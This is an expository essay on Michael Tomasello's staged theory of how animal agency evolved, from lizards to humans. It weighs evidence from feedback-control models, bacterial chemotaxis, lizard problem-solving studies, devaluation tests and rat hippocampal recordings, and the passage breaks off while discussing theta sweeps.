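# The staged account of agency: from goal-directed to intentional, rational and socially normative agents

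## What does the staged account of agency claim?

The staged account of agency is a theory in comparative psychology about how animals came to control their own behaviour. The psychologist Michael Tomasello set it out in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). He uses "agency" to mean a way of organising behaviour in which the individual animal directs and controls its own actions towards goals. He proposes that the lineage from the first vertebrates to modern humans passed through four kinds of agent, which he calls goal-directed, intentional, rational and socially normative.

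### Control rather than complexity

In *Die Evolution des Handelns*, the German edition of the book, Tomasello (2024) argues that agency concerns how an animal does things, whatever those things are. He begins by asking why most people find primates and other mammals cleverer than insects. His answer is that mammals seem to make informed decisions, within limits, about what to do next, whereas a spider's evolved biology largely settles how it builds its web. The 
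complexity of the behaviour does not explain the difference, since ants build anthills, spiders weave webs, and bees tell their hive-mates where the nectar is, and no monkey does anything plainly more complicated.

His usual example is a squirrel hiding a nut. Squirrels everywhere do this, so the habit is clearly inherited. But a squirrel can't inherit knowledge of where to put a particular nut in a particular garden, so it has to look around and decide. He explained to the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape* that the squirrel makes this decision itself, using decision-making apparatus supplied by evolution.

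On this account, agency does not depend on whether a behavior is innate or learned. An animal may have an inborn taste for sugar and still act as an agent, provided it treats the taste as one consideration among several and is not compelled to eat every sweet thing it meets. Flexibility does not have to come from learning either, since chimpanzees sometimes use an unfamiliar tool flexibly the first time they handle it. Control also comes in degrees and varies across an individual animal's activities. A person decides what to have for dinner, for example, but blinks without deciding to when a fly comes at the eye. Tomasello allows that even ants, spiders and bees make a few decisions of their own, under tight constraints.

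Tomasello uses feedback control to explain how an animal can "decide" without a little man in its head. Like a thermostat, the animal compares what it senses with a goal and acts on the difference. A century ago vitalists held that living things contain a special life substance, but living things consist of the same stuff as everything else, organised in a special way. Tomasello argues that agents, too, are distinguished by their organisation and not by an extra ingredient.

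Tomasello does not count every animal as an agent. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, moves through organic muck eating bacteria, and leaves when it finds none or senses something noxious. According to emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, the first post in a blog series on the book, Tomasello classes the worm as an "animate actor" without agency. He finds it hard to imagine that so few neurons could support a goal, let alone flexible ways of reaching one. Flexibility is his main evidence for agency throughout, because an agent keeps working towards its goal even in circumstances that are new to it.

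### Four kinds of agent and their tiers

| Kind of agent | Ancestor | Living stand-in | Control added | Problem that favoured it, in Tomasello's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Lizards | An action tier, on which the animal perceives, compares with its goal, and acts or holds off | Prey and predators that move unpredictably |
| Intentional | Early mammals | Squirrels and rats | An executive tier, which plans, chooses between options and inhibits action | Competition with other animals, including members of the same group |
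| Rational | Early great apes | Great apes, chiefly chimpanzees | A reflective tier, which monitors and evaluates the executive tier | Social competition over food, in which it pays to understand rivals |
| Socially normative | Early humans (*Homo heidelbergensis*), then *Homo sapiens* | Young children | No further tier inside the individual; partners, and later whole groups, regulate one another by shared standards | Food that nobody could get alone; later, competition between groups |

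Tomasello (2024), in *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, gives a compact version of what the tiers do. An animal with only the action tier makes go/no-go decisions: here is an opportunity, take it or leave it. It can stop itself, but only by a global freeze that halts whatever it is doing. The executive tier sits above this and supervises it. With it the animal can represent actions that it has not yet performed, along with their likely results. That makes an either/or decision possible, and an either/or decision requires the animal to suppress the rejected option before it moves. The reflective tier supervises the executive tier in turn. An animal that has one can go back over a decision it has already made and assess whether it still looks right given new information. (The 2024 paper uses "metacognitive" where the book has "rational" and "reflective". The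 architecture is the same.)

In *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, Tomasello links the evolution of a second executive tier in apes to understanding other minds. Many mammals monitor their own behaviour. He argues that great apes also monitor the goals and perceptions that go into their decisions, and that an ape competing with others benefits if it can attribute the same sort of goals and perceptions to its rivals. On this view, apes use the same or similar processes to understand their own minds and those of others.

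In the conversation with Carroll, Tomasello distinguishes the shared agency of humans, in the last row of the table, from three types of individual agency. When two people hunt together, they have a joint goal, both know it is joint, and each may appeal to it to correct the other. He separates this joint agency between partners, which he links to *Homo heidelbergensis*, from the collective agency of a whole cultural group, which he links to *Homo sapiens*. He roughly dates collaborative hunting to less than a million years ago, perhaps half a million, and distinct cultural groups to between 100,000 and 200,000 years ago.

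Tomasello also thinks that an animal is conscious when it uses its executive tier to attend to its own goals, actions and experience. In his view, agents without this tier have only basic sentience, meaning that they attend to the outside world and experience it.

### Getting food, from lizards to people

A lizard that lives on insects has to leave cover, find a place with insects, pick one and catch it, all while watching for predators. emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* follows this sequence in a video of a pet lizard. The lizard sees a cricket, takes a few steps, pauses and charges; when it misses, it chases the cricket again in short bursts. In a second video, a wild lizard sees a python, stops eating and then runs. Tomasello (2025), in *Attention in evolutionary perspective*, argues that attention evolved for decisions of this kind, and that its target is a whole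 situation (such as a cricket within reach and no snake nearby) rather than an isolated stimulus. This behavior is much more than reflex, but at each step the lizard decides only whether to act, and on Tomasello's account it never compares two options.

A squirrel that sees a nut on the branch below can jump down to it, or retreat to the trunk and run down. It looks at the nut, then at the trunk, then back at the nut. Tomasello interprets this as the squirrel comparing both routes in its imagination, forming an intention by choosing one, and only then moving. But a squirrel that was merely judging the distance of the jump might look around in the same way, so the case for an executive tier has to rest on controlled experiments.

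Tomasello uses "rational" to describe apes that infer hidden causes and what others see and want, and that also check their own decisions. In one experiment he discusses, chimpanzees treated the tilt of a balance beam as a sign that the opaque cup at its lower end held a banana. In another, which he described to Carroll, a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one, and some of the food lay on her side of a barrier. She behaved as if she knew that the dominant could not see it. For the checking of decisions, emptywheel reports his example of an ape whose way of handling blocks works for most of them but fails for one. The ape tries to find out why that one is different. Tomasello attributes this to the reflective tier, because the ape has stopped simply carrying out its plan and has begun to examine it.

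Human foragers also work with partners. When two people can get good food only by working together, each depends on the other but can also leave for a better partner, so a hunter who takes all the meat will soon have no one to hunt with. Kling's review of the book, *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, describes the contrast Tomasello relies on. A chimpanzee that unexpectedly gets her reward first takes it and leaves, while a young child in the same position keeps working until her partner has a reward too. When a child does fail to cooperate, the other protests that this isn't fair, and the offender usually gives way. emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* explains that the control loop now runs through a "we" that both children have set up and that either may enforce. Tomasello infers a sense of obligation from such behaviour, but a child would also stay to help out of simple friendliness,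 so the contrast with chimpanzees leaves that inference open.

These cases come from different tasks, some from laboratories and some from observations of animals. They clarify what he means by each kind of agent, but that doesn't show that the kinds exist.

### What makes something a stage

Each kind of agent keeps what the earlier kinds had. A squirrel perceives and acts on an action tier much as a lizard does, but it also has an executive tier above that. A chimpanzee has both of these tiers and a reflective tier. Humans have all of these tiers, and still breathe and swallow without deciding to. Tomasello regards this layering as the usual way biological complexity builds up.

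A stage is a type of control architecture, not a measure of intelligence or a phase that a lineage leaves behind. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), Tomasello sorts psychological agents by the architecture they use to regulate themselves. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he calls the architectures in the lineage leading to humans "qualitatively distinct". This is slightly at odds with his 2024 paper on executive regulation, where he says that the transition from one form to the next was gradual. Both statements can be true if the ingredients of an executive tier accumulated slowly but either/or choice became possible only once enough of them were in place. In that case, some animals must have had only some of the ingredients, and the typology has no category for them.

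The order is less fixed than the table suggests. In the same 2024 paper, Tomasello also finds these architectures in children's development. Infants are goal-directed agents until about nine months, the executive tier appears between nine and twelve months, and the reflective tier appears at three to four years. Joint agency arrives with the executive tier, two years or more before the reflective one, whereas in evolution he places it after the great apes had become reflective. If toddlers can share goals without a reflective tier, the sequence from rational to socially normative agents would be a claim about what happened on one lineage, not about a necessary order.

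### Reading ancestors off living animals

Researchers cannot experiment on early mammals, so Tomasello borrows a method from comparative biology. As Spinuzzi (2023) summarises it in *Reading :: The Evolution of Agency*, researchers use fossil evidence about ancient bodies and the course of evolution to choose living species as models for extinct ones.

Living lizards are not ancestors of humans, and their line has been evolving for as long as the human line since the two split. The inference from squirrels to early mammals holds only if squirrels inherited their executive tier from those mammals, rather than the tier arising later among rodents. Evidence from mammals distantly related to squirrels would help to decide between these possibilities, but rats are less informative because they are also rodents.

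The typology also requires that lizards lack an executive tier and squirrels a reflective one, which is hard to show because an animal can fail a test for many reasons. Tomasello, who knows this problem from his work with apes, told Carroll that a failure is informative when the animal passes a control task that differs only slightly from the one it fails, and when children pass both. He calls this a "good negative". To meet the first condition, the claim about lizards needs pairs of tasks that differ only in whether they require comparing options, with lizards passing the task that doesn't and failing the one that does.

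Tomasello follows a single line of descent because he wants to explain human agency. Insects and octopuses fall outside it, and he says he doesn't know about them. In a passage that emptywheel quotes, he writes that crows and parrots have almost certainly evolved executive control similar to that of mammals, but separately, and he calls this "a story for someone else to tell". The table therefore doesn't rank animals on other branches of the tree of life, although crows and octopuses may still pose problems for it.

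Tomasello starts his account with lizards partly for convenience. He notes that the first vertebrates were fish, but there is little research on fish, and lizards are better models for the first vertebrates on land. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, a paper that agrees with him that agency has levels, finds no reason to start with reptiles, because many fish and some invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways and it is hard to draw a line. Tomasello concedes that the book leaves open when the first goal appeared. He guesses that organisms without a nervous system have no goals, and he denies that *C. elegans* pursues any, even though it has a nervous system.

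## What is the simplest thing that counts as pursuing a goal?

Tomasello denies that the roundworm *C. elegans* pursues a goal, even though it has sensors and a nervous system and moves towards food. He needs to explain why the worm falls short of his minimum for pursuing a goal. He relies on feedback control, but that can't be enough, because household appliances and bacteria have it too, and he wants to exclude them as well.

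### The feedback loop

A feedback loop has a goal value, a sensor, a comparison and an action. Suppose someone sets a room thermostat to 20 degrees. The thermometer reads 15, the device subtracts 15 from 20, and the heater comes on because the room is 5 degrees too cold. The heat warms the room, the thermometer gives a new reading, and the cycle repeats. The loop is closed because the action changes the quantity the sensor measures. A heater on a timer lacks that link, so it keeps heating even when the room is too hot.

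In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow used this loop to make purpose a respectable scientific concept. They called behaviour teleological if the remaining distance from a goal steers it, as it does in a target-seeking torpedo. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock's behaviour is not teleological in this sense because its hands are not heading for any final position. Some strikes at prey don't involve feedback either. A frog, for example, may get no new information about a fly's position once it has started to snap at it. A cat chasing a mouse corrects its errors and also predicts, running to where the mouse is going to be. The paper therefore ranked prediction above simple feedback, so the idea of sorting animals and machines by how they control themselves is much older than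 Tomasello's book.

The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram wanted the loop to replace the reflex as the basic unit of behaviour. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) they described a test-operate-test-exit unit. A carpenter checks whether a nail is flush with the wood (test), hits it if it isn't (operate), checks again (test), and stops when it is flush (exit). Hitting the nail consists of smaller units of the same kind, for lifting the hammer and bringing it down. William Powers, in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), arranged loops in a hierarchy in which the output of a higher loop sets the goal value for the loops below. Tomasello's tiers form a similar hierarchy. Powers argued that animals control what they perceive and let their movements vary as needed. A driver in a gusty crosswind turns the wheel back and forth, while the view of the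 lane ahead hardly changes.

### The arithmetic of a thermostat

Let x(t) be the room's temperature at step t, r the goal value, and k a number that fixes how strongly the device responds to an error. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(r − x(t))

With r = 20, x(0) = 15 and k = 0.5, the heater closes half of the remaining gap at each step, so the temperature runs 15, 17.5, 18.75, 19.375 and so on. In general, each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. Too strong a response overshoots the target. If the device can cool as well as heat, a k between 1 and 2 makes the temperature swing above and below 20 before it settles, and a k above 2 makes the swings grow. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared such overcorrection to the tremor of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

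A real room also loses heat. If it loses d degrees at every step, the rule becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(r − x(t)) − d

The temperature stops changing when the heating equals the loss, that is, when k(r − x) = d. So the room settles d/k degrees below the goal. With d = 1 and k = 0.5, it stays at 18. This rule cannot close the gap, because an error of zero would turn the heater off while heat kept leaking out. A larger k narrows the gap, but k has to stay below 2, so in this example the room stays more than half a degree too cold.

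Integral control removes the remaining error by keeping a running total of past errors, S(t), and letting the heater respond to that as well:

S(t+1) = S(t) + (r − x(t))

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(r − x(t)) + mS(t) − d

While the room is too cold, S grows and the heater puts out more heat. The system can come to rest only when the error is zero, because any error changes S. At that point S equals d/m, which is just enough to replace the lost heat. With m = 0.1, a room that starts at 18 with S at zero reaches 20 in about ten steps, overshoots by less than a tenth of a degree and settles. The device does this without a sensor for heat loss.

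### What a bacterium controls

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, has a controller of this kind. It swims in straight runs and every so often tumbles, which leaves it facing in a random direction. Receptors on its surface promote tumbling when they are active. Food molecules make them less active, so a bacterium swimming into richer water keeps going for longer. Two enzymes then return the receptors to their usual activity. One keeps adding methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and the other removes methyl groups from active receptors only. Without these enzymes, a bacterium in evenly rich water would hardly ever tumble and would miss any further rise in food.

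If A is receptor activity and M is the amount of methylation, M changes at the rate R − BA, where R is the steady rate of adding and B is the strength of the stripping. M stops changing only when A = R/B, however much food is around. M is therefore a running total of A's past departures from R/B, and it plays the same role as S in the thermostat. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues (2000) identified integral control in a leading model of this pathway. They argued that any system needs integral control to return so exactly to its baseline despite variation in its components.

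The goal value in this loop is a level of receptor activity. Nothing in the loop represents food or its location. The bacterium drifts towards food because its receptors take a little while to return to baseline, and until they do, it tumbles less if it is heading the right way. Saying that it is trying to reach the food describes the result correctly but misidentifies the controlled quantity.

### Why Tomasello asks for more

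For Tomasello, a goal-directed agent also has to act flexibly and attend to situations that bear on its goal. A thermostat with a broken heater keeps signaling for heat because it has one response and no way of finding another. A bacterium has two responses, running and tumbling. A lizard that misses a cricket can chase it, wait for it or give up. Unlike the thermostat, which responds to a single quantity, the lizard responds to a situation, by which Tomasello means a set of relations that matter because of the animal's goal.

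The line between organisms that pursue goals and those that don't is not sharp. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* cites research in which a bacterium's metabolic state constantly alters its response to a gradient, so more than one condition affects what even a bacterium does. *C. elegans* can presumably combine more conditions than a bacterium can, and Tomasello's doubt that its 302 neurons could support a goal is a weak argument without experimental evidence.

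Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, use a much weaker criterion and count a household thermostat as an agent. They say a system has a goal whenever an experimenter can deal with it effectively using the tools of control theory or behavioural science, and their definition of an agent also includes viruses, corporations and computer programs. They do grade agents, and they follow William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means, which is close to Tomasello's flexibility. Their disagreement with Tomasello is partly about what it means to say that a system has a goal. Levin and Resnik treat this as a hypothesis about the best way to deal with the system, and accept that the answer depends on the observer. Tomasello is making a claim about how the animal itself is organised, and showing that an experimenter finds it useful to talk about goals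 doesn't settle that claim.

### How flexible are lizards?

Lizards can mark the lowest stage of agency only if their behaviour is more flexible than a fixed hunting routine. The best-known evidence comes from Manuel Leal and Brian Powell's *Behavioural flexibility and problem-solving in a tropical lizard* (2012). They presented six *Anolis evermanni*, a tree-living species from Puerto Rico, with a fly larva in a well covered by a plastic lid, an obstacle lizards don't meet in nature. Four removed the lid by biting it or pushing it aside, and learned to choose its colour over another. When the experimenters moved the reward to the other colour, two lizards switched.

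Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2011), in *On the flexibility of lizards' cognition*, objected that the lizards learned the colours gradually, and that the two that reversed their choice did so after about 58 trials. In an article by Milius for *Science News*, Kacelnik adds that fish, flies and bees also learn discriminations and reversals. The objection is a good one for the colours, because a simple learning rule will produce a slow reversal. After each trial, the animal's tendency to choose a colour moves a fraction of the way towards the reward it has just received. This is the thermostat equation again, with the tendency as x and the reward as r. A lizard that follows this rule doesn't have to compare the two lids, since it can approach one colour and leave the other alone. The objection is weaker for the lids themselves, because the lizards reached the same larva with different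 movements on an object that was new to them.

The result does not extend to all anoles, let alone all lizards. Powell (2012), in *A Comparative Study of Habitat Complexity, Neuroanatomy, and Cognitive Behavior*, gave similar tasks to two related species. *Anolis pulchellus* needed more trials to learn the lid task, and only one *Anolis cristatellus* managed either the lid task or the reversal. *A. evermanni* was also less wary of new objects, which may account for some of its success. An animal may therefore fail these tasks because it fears the apparatus, so failure is weak evidence that it lacks goals. Powell also found that flexibility on one task was not associated with flexibility on another, which makes it hard to place a whole species at a single stage of agency.

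Wild lizards have done well on a different problem. In *Thinking outside the box*, Storks and Leal tested brown anoles (*Anolis sagrei*) in a forest fragment in the Bahamas. This lizard hunts by watching from a tree trunk, then sprinting straight to its prey and striking. Storks and Leal tethered a live maggot inside a transparent half-cylinder open at both ends, so a direct strike hit the plastic and the lizard had to go round. Of the 17 lizards that took part, 9 met the criterion of reaching the maggot in seven of their last eight trials. Five of those came to favour one side, one favoured an entrance with a particular pattern, and three showed no preference. The lizards that solved the problem struck the plastic less often with practice.

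This is closer to what Tomasello means, since the goal stays the same while the usual way of reaching it stops working. But the evidence is limited. Storks and Leal put the probability of meeting their criterion by chance at about 3 per cent, treating each trial as a coin toss. An animal given 15 minutes with a cylinder open at both ends need not have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding by luck. The decline in errors was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the analysis included only successful trials. *Lizards and tortoises show evidence of low inhibitory control* (Santacà, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that other species may be worse at holding back.

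Getting faster at a task doesn't show that an animal has learned where its goal is. Bezzina, Amiel and Shine (2014), in *Does Invasion Success Reflect Superior Cognitive Ability?*, ran two species of Australian skink through a maze with food in it. Both species found the food sooner in later trials, but only because they spent less time frozen. They took wrong turns as often at the end as at the beginning. Better evidence of spatial learning comes from the bearded dragon *Pogona vitticeps*. In *ReptiLearn* (2024), an automated cage let these lizards explore with no human present. They learned to visit an unmarked spot to get a reward somewhere else, and adapted when the experimenters changed the arrangement. Landová, Chomik and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Leopard Geckos (Eublepharis macularius) in a Morris Water Maze Task*, found that leopard geckos can remember the way to a hidden platform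 in a water maze for two months, but not for six.

These studies provide evidence of flexible behaviour in several lizard species, which makes it hard to describe lizards as acting only on reflex. They don't establish that a lizard acts because it expects a particular result and wants it.

### Goal or habit?

Psychologists have a test for whether an animal's action is directed at a goal. In *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation*, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then removed the lever and made one group of rats ill after they ate the earned pellets, and another group ill after they ate the free ones. When the lever was returned, pressing it delivered nothing, so the rats could not learn anything new about pressing it. The rats averse to the earned pellets pressed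 less than the other group.

A habit cannot explain this result. If the sight of the lever alone triggered pressing, both groups should have pressed equally, since the illness never followed a press. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced and combined this with what they later learned about the food. Adams (1982) found that after much longer training, rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. An animal's action can therefore start out goal-directed and become a habit.

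Reversal learning is a weaker test than devaluation. In a reversal, the experimenter changes which action produces food, and the animal can adjust by trial and error without any idea of what it is working for. Devaluation leaves the link between action and food alone and changes how much the animal wants the food. The free pellets in Adams and Dickinson's design rule out a general loss of appetite or a general effect of illness. This control matters because a bacterium's response to a gradient also depends on its metabolic state, so a drop in activity after feeding would prove very little. Sensitivity to the goal is not enough by itself either. A heater stops at once when its thermostat is turned down to 10, but the thermostat has not learned a connection between an action and its outcome.

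Nearly all the evidence from this test comes from mammals, chiefly rodents and people. For fish and reptiles, researchers have mostly relied on reversal. *Behavioral flexibility*, a 2020 review, lists such studies on northern pike, guppies and tree skinks. None of the lizard experiments described above devalued the reward after training, and a full version of the rat experiment, with a learned action and a control food, seems never to have been done with lizards. Makoto Mizunami and colleagues (2019) came closer with insects. In *Development of behavioural automaticity by extended Pavlovian training in an insect*, they taught crickets that an odour signalled water. Crickets that had drunk their fill stopped responding to the odour if their training had been brief, but still responded if it had been long. This resembles the pattern in rats, but the crickets had learned a signal rather than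 an action, and drinking their fill is a less specific change than acquiring an aversion to one food.

Researchers have not run the standard test of goal-directed action on the species Tomasello uses to represent his first stage. If the species failed, that would not refute him outright, because his definition requires flexible control, not this particular kind of learning. But trial-and-error habits would then be a serious rival explanation of much of the flexibility he points to.

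### Should the line be lower, or is there a line at all?

Rosslenbroich and his co-authors put the lower limit of agency at the origin of life. They define agency as an organism's overall autonomous activity in maintaining itself and dealing with its surroundings, and divide it into five levels. A cell that makes proteins and repairs its membrane is already at level 1. Level 2 covers growth and maturation, and level 3 covers directed responses, including reflexes and a bacterium following a gradient. At level 4, an animal can choose between several ways of reaching a goal, as a hunting lion does. At level 5, it can hold in mind a goal unrelated to its present state.

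On this scheme Tomasello's goal-directed and intentional agents both overlap with level 4, so the step from lizards to squirrels, which he thinks is a change of architecture, falls inside a single level. Rosslenbroich and colleagues also doubt one of his favourite examples. They cite the view that squirrels bury nuts by a fixed action pattern and not with a preconceived goal. (Both could be right, if the urge to bury is fixed and the choice of place is not.)

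Their main argument is that psychological agency always presupposes a living organism. That is true, but it doesn't make metabolism a form of agency. Digestion also presupposes a living organism. If everything alive is an agent at level 1, calling something an agent means only that it is alive, and the higher levels have to supply all the interesting distinctions. Their objection to starting with reptiles is much stronger, because it requires only that some fish behave as flexibly as lizards.

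James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, by contrast, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept traditionally used for human behaviour, and that extending it to all of biology risks implying a hidden self-awareness in every living thing. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) criticise the claim that every organism has a capacity for self-determining activity that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain, calling it theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that such a claim would need very good evidence, but objects that their criticism is aimed too broadly.

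Their criticism does not really apply to Tomasello, who explains agency by a control mechanism, explains that mechanism by natural selection, and never extends agency to all organisms. A requirement that true agents consciously reflect on their options would be a bigger problem for him, because it would rule out lizards and possibly squirrels. But it would exclude the early stages by definition, without showing that his account of how lizards control their behaviour is wrong.

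Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, separate two questions that this dispute tends to run together. The first is whether something is a candidate for having goals. To answer it, they imagine moving the thing to a random spot in its normal environment and ask whether it could keep itself going and reproduce. A bacterium could, and so could a whole honeybee colony. A gene or a heart could not, because each works only in its proper place inside something larger. The second question is whether a candidate represents its goal, which they deliberately leave open. Worms and lizards therefore both pass the test, so it cannot settle where Tomasello's first stage begins.

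The other question is whether an explanation that mentions goals is useful. Bourrat and Barron think it can be, even for things that aren't candidates. For example, "the heart is for pumping blood" is short and often all that anyone needs. But such explanations can also mislead researchers. Biologists once thought that worker bees served their queen, so they overlooked how much the workers collectively control her.

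Tomasello can defend his line better with this second question than with the number of neurons. A short account of receptors and enzymes explains how *E. coli* climbs a gradient, and saying that it wants food adds little and misidentifies what the loop controls. But a goal helps predict what an anole will do in front of a transparent cylinder with a maggot inside. If we know that the lizard is after the maggot, we can expect it to try the open ends once a direct strike has failed, which we couldn't expect from a list of its usual hunting movements. Experiments on fish and worms are needed to find out how early in animal evolution goals begin to explain behavior in this way, and there is no particular reason to assume that lizards came first.

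## Do rats weigh their options before they choose?

Rats in mazes look back and forth between paths, much as Tomasello's squirrel looks between the nut and the trunk, and neuroscientists can record a rat's brain activity while it hesitates. These recordings are directly relevant to Tomasello's second stage, the intentional agent, because they can help show whether comparing options determines what the animal does.

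### Hesitation at the junction

In the 1930s the psychologists Karl Muenzinger and Edward Tolman described rats that paused at a fork in a maze and turned towards one path, then the other, before taking either. This became known as vicarious trial and error, because Tolman thought the rat was mentally sampling the outcome of each option instead of walking down each path. *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* describes one of Tolman's tasks, in which a black door led to a reward and a white door to an empty room. The rats moved their heads from door to door while they were learning, and did so less once their performance had settled. According to *The hippocampus and exploration*, Tolman saw three phases. A rat first chooses at random without hesitating, then hesitates often while its choices improve, and stops hesitating when they are about as good as they will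 get.

Researchers now measure the behaviour from video. If φ is the direction in which the rat's head is moving, the total turning during one pass through the choice point is

I = ∫ |dφ/dt| dt

The absolute value keeps left and right turns from cancelling. A rat that swings 40 degrees left, 80 right and 40 left ends up facing the way it started, but its total is 160 degrees. To standardise the score, researchers subtract the average over all passes and divide by the standard deviation. If the average is 100 degrees and the standard deviation is 30, this pass scores 2, which marks it as unusually hesitant. The score measures only turning, so a rat sniffing the floor could score just as high.

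Rats hesitate most when a choice is hard. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reports hesitation early in learning, when the outcomes differ only slightly, when rats start from a new place, when rewards have changed and when evidence conflicts. The hesitation goes away when a simple routine will do, such as always turning left at a certain cue. In his review *Vicarious trial and error* (2016), the neuroscientist A. David Redish interpreted this pattern as a sign of deliberation giving way to habit, much as lever pressing becomes habitual in overtrained rats.

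Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, followed the change within blocks of trials that each contained two choices. A mixture of two strategies explained the rats' behaviour best: working out where each action leads, and repeating whatever has paid off. Hesitation at the first choice point declined as a rat went on repeating the same choice. At the second it rose only when the first choice had led somewhere unexpected. (The original abstract had the first result backwards, and Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Corrigendum*, put it right.)

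Deliberation would explain all of this, but so would a simpler account based on competing habits. A rat with two habits of nearly equal strength might turn one way and then the other because neither is strong enough to prevail. Rats hesitate when the rewards differ little or the rules have just changed, which is when the habits would be most evenly matched, so head movements alone can't show which account is right.

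Researchers have also seen the behaviour in monkeys and people. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged* proposes that it arose in early mammals, which Tomasello classes as intentional agents. But finding it in rats, monkeys and people is weak evidence for such an early origin, because rodents and primates are fairly close relatives whose common ancestor lived long after the first mammals.

### Places the rat is not in

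The hippocampus, which mammals need for remembering places and events, contains place cells. Each of these neurons fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. Once researchers know where each cell fires, they can work backwards from a burst of activity to a location. For a short time window of length τ, the usual calculation is

P(x | n) ∝ P(x) ∏ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ exp(−τfᵢ(x))

Here x is a possible location, nᵢ is the number of times cell i fired, fᵢ(x) is its average firing rate at x, and P(x) is the probability of x before looking at the cells. Suppose one cell averages 10 spikes a second in the left arm of a maze and 1 in the right, and a second cell averages 1 in the left and 10 in the right. If the first fires once and the second doesn't fire, the left arm is ten times as likely as the right, provided both were equally likely beforehand. With a hundred cells, the estimate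 can be accurate to within several centimetres.

The location decoded from a rat's neural activity is usually where the rat is. In *Neural ensembles in CA3 transiently encode paths forward of the animal at a decision point*, Johnson and Redish (2007) found that it is sometimes further ahead. They recorded from CA3, a part of the hippocampus, as rats ran through T-shaped junctions. When a rat paused at a junction, the decoded location moved down one arm and then the other while the rat stayed where it was. The decoded location moved ahead of the rat more than behind it, so it was unlikely to be a memory of the path just travelled. This is close to what Tolman had imagined, and explaining the pause as a conflict between two habits doesn't predict it.

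Kenneth Kay and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, found a faster and more regular version. When a rat moves, activity in its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second (the theta rhythm). In each cycle, the location decoded from this activity tends to sweep from the rat's position to places ahead. As rats approached a fork, the sweeps could alternate between the two arms, one arm per cycle, for many cycles in a row. Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022), members of the same group, argue in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* that the hippocampus represents possibilities and does not just replay or predict actual experience. But the alternation also occurred while rats ran without pausing, and it did not predict which arm they would take.

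Other neural activity does predict the choice. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021) decoded activity on the slower timescale of the whole run. While a rat was still on the shared stem of the maze, they could predict its turn better than chance. If the choice can already be decoded before the junction, the alternating sweeps on the same stretch may have little effect on it.

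Weighing options also requires estimating what each is worth. Steiner and Redish (2014) looked for this in *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret in rat decision-making on a neuroeconomic task*. Rats had an hour to run round a loop with four feeding sites, each with its own flavour, and a tone at each site signalled how long they would have to wait for food. When a rat skipped a short wait and then met a long one, cells in the orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum, two regions involved in valuing rewards, represented the action the rat had passed up. The rats often looked back at the skipped site, were more likely to accept the long wait, and ate faster afterwards. These effects were weaker when the rats had taken the good offer or skipped a bad one, so a disappointing second offer does not fully explain them.

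It is less clear whether this is regret. On a similar task, *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* found that people who had missed a good offer were less likely to accept a poor one, the opposite of what the rats did. Whether we call it regret matters little for Tomasello's purposes, because the rat's brain represented the alternative after the decision, when it could no longer affect the choice.

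### Sweeps into empty air

The main challenge to reading theta sweeps as deliberation comes from Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*. They recorded hundreds of cells at a time in 16 rats looking for scattered crumbs in an open box with no fork and nothing to choose between. The recordings came mainly from the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus. Sweeps still appeared in this region, extending about 22 centimetres and pointing about 24 degrees to one side of the head and then to the other. About 80 per cent of sets of three successive sweeps alternated strictly, against 61 per cent when the researchers shuffled the directions.

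On raised tracks, the sweeps ran off the edge into places the rats had never been and could not go. They also continued in darkness and during REM sleep. Vollan and colleagues suggest that the sweeps are an efficient way of sampling nearby space. They simulated an agent that always pointed its next sweep where it would overlap least with earlier ones, and it soon settled into alternating left and right. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* (Ji, Chu and colleagues, 2025) explains the alternation with a simpler mechanism, in which neurons that have just fired are harder to fire again, so activity shifts to the other side.

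This casts doubt on the earlier maze experiments because the decoding can only return places for which it has firing rates, usually those the rat has visited. In *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) simulated a rat whose sweeps went straight out to the left and right, ignoring the shape of the T-maze it was on. Standard decoding made a sweep into the empty space ahead and to the left look like a run up the stem and into the left arm. The simulated rat therefore seemed to be considering both arms, although it had no mechanism for considering options.

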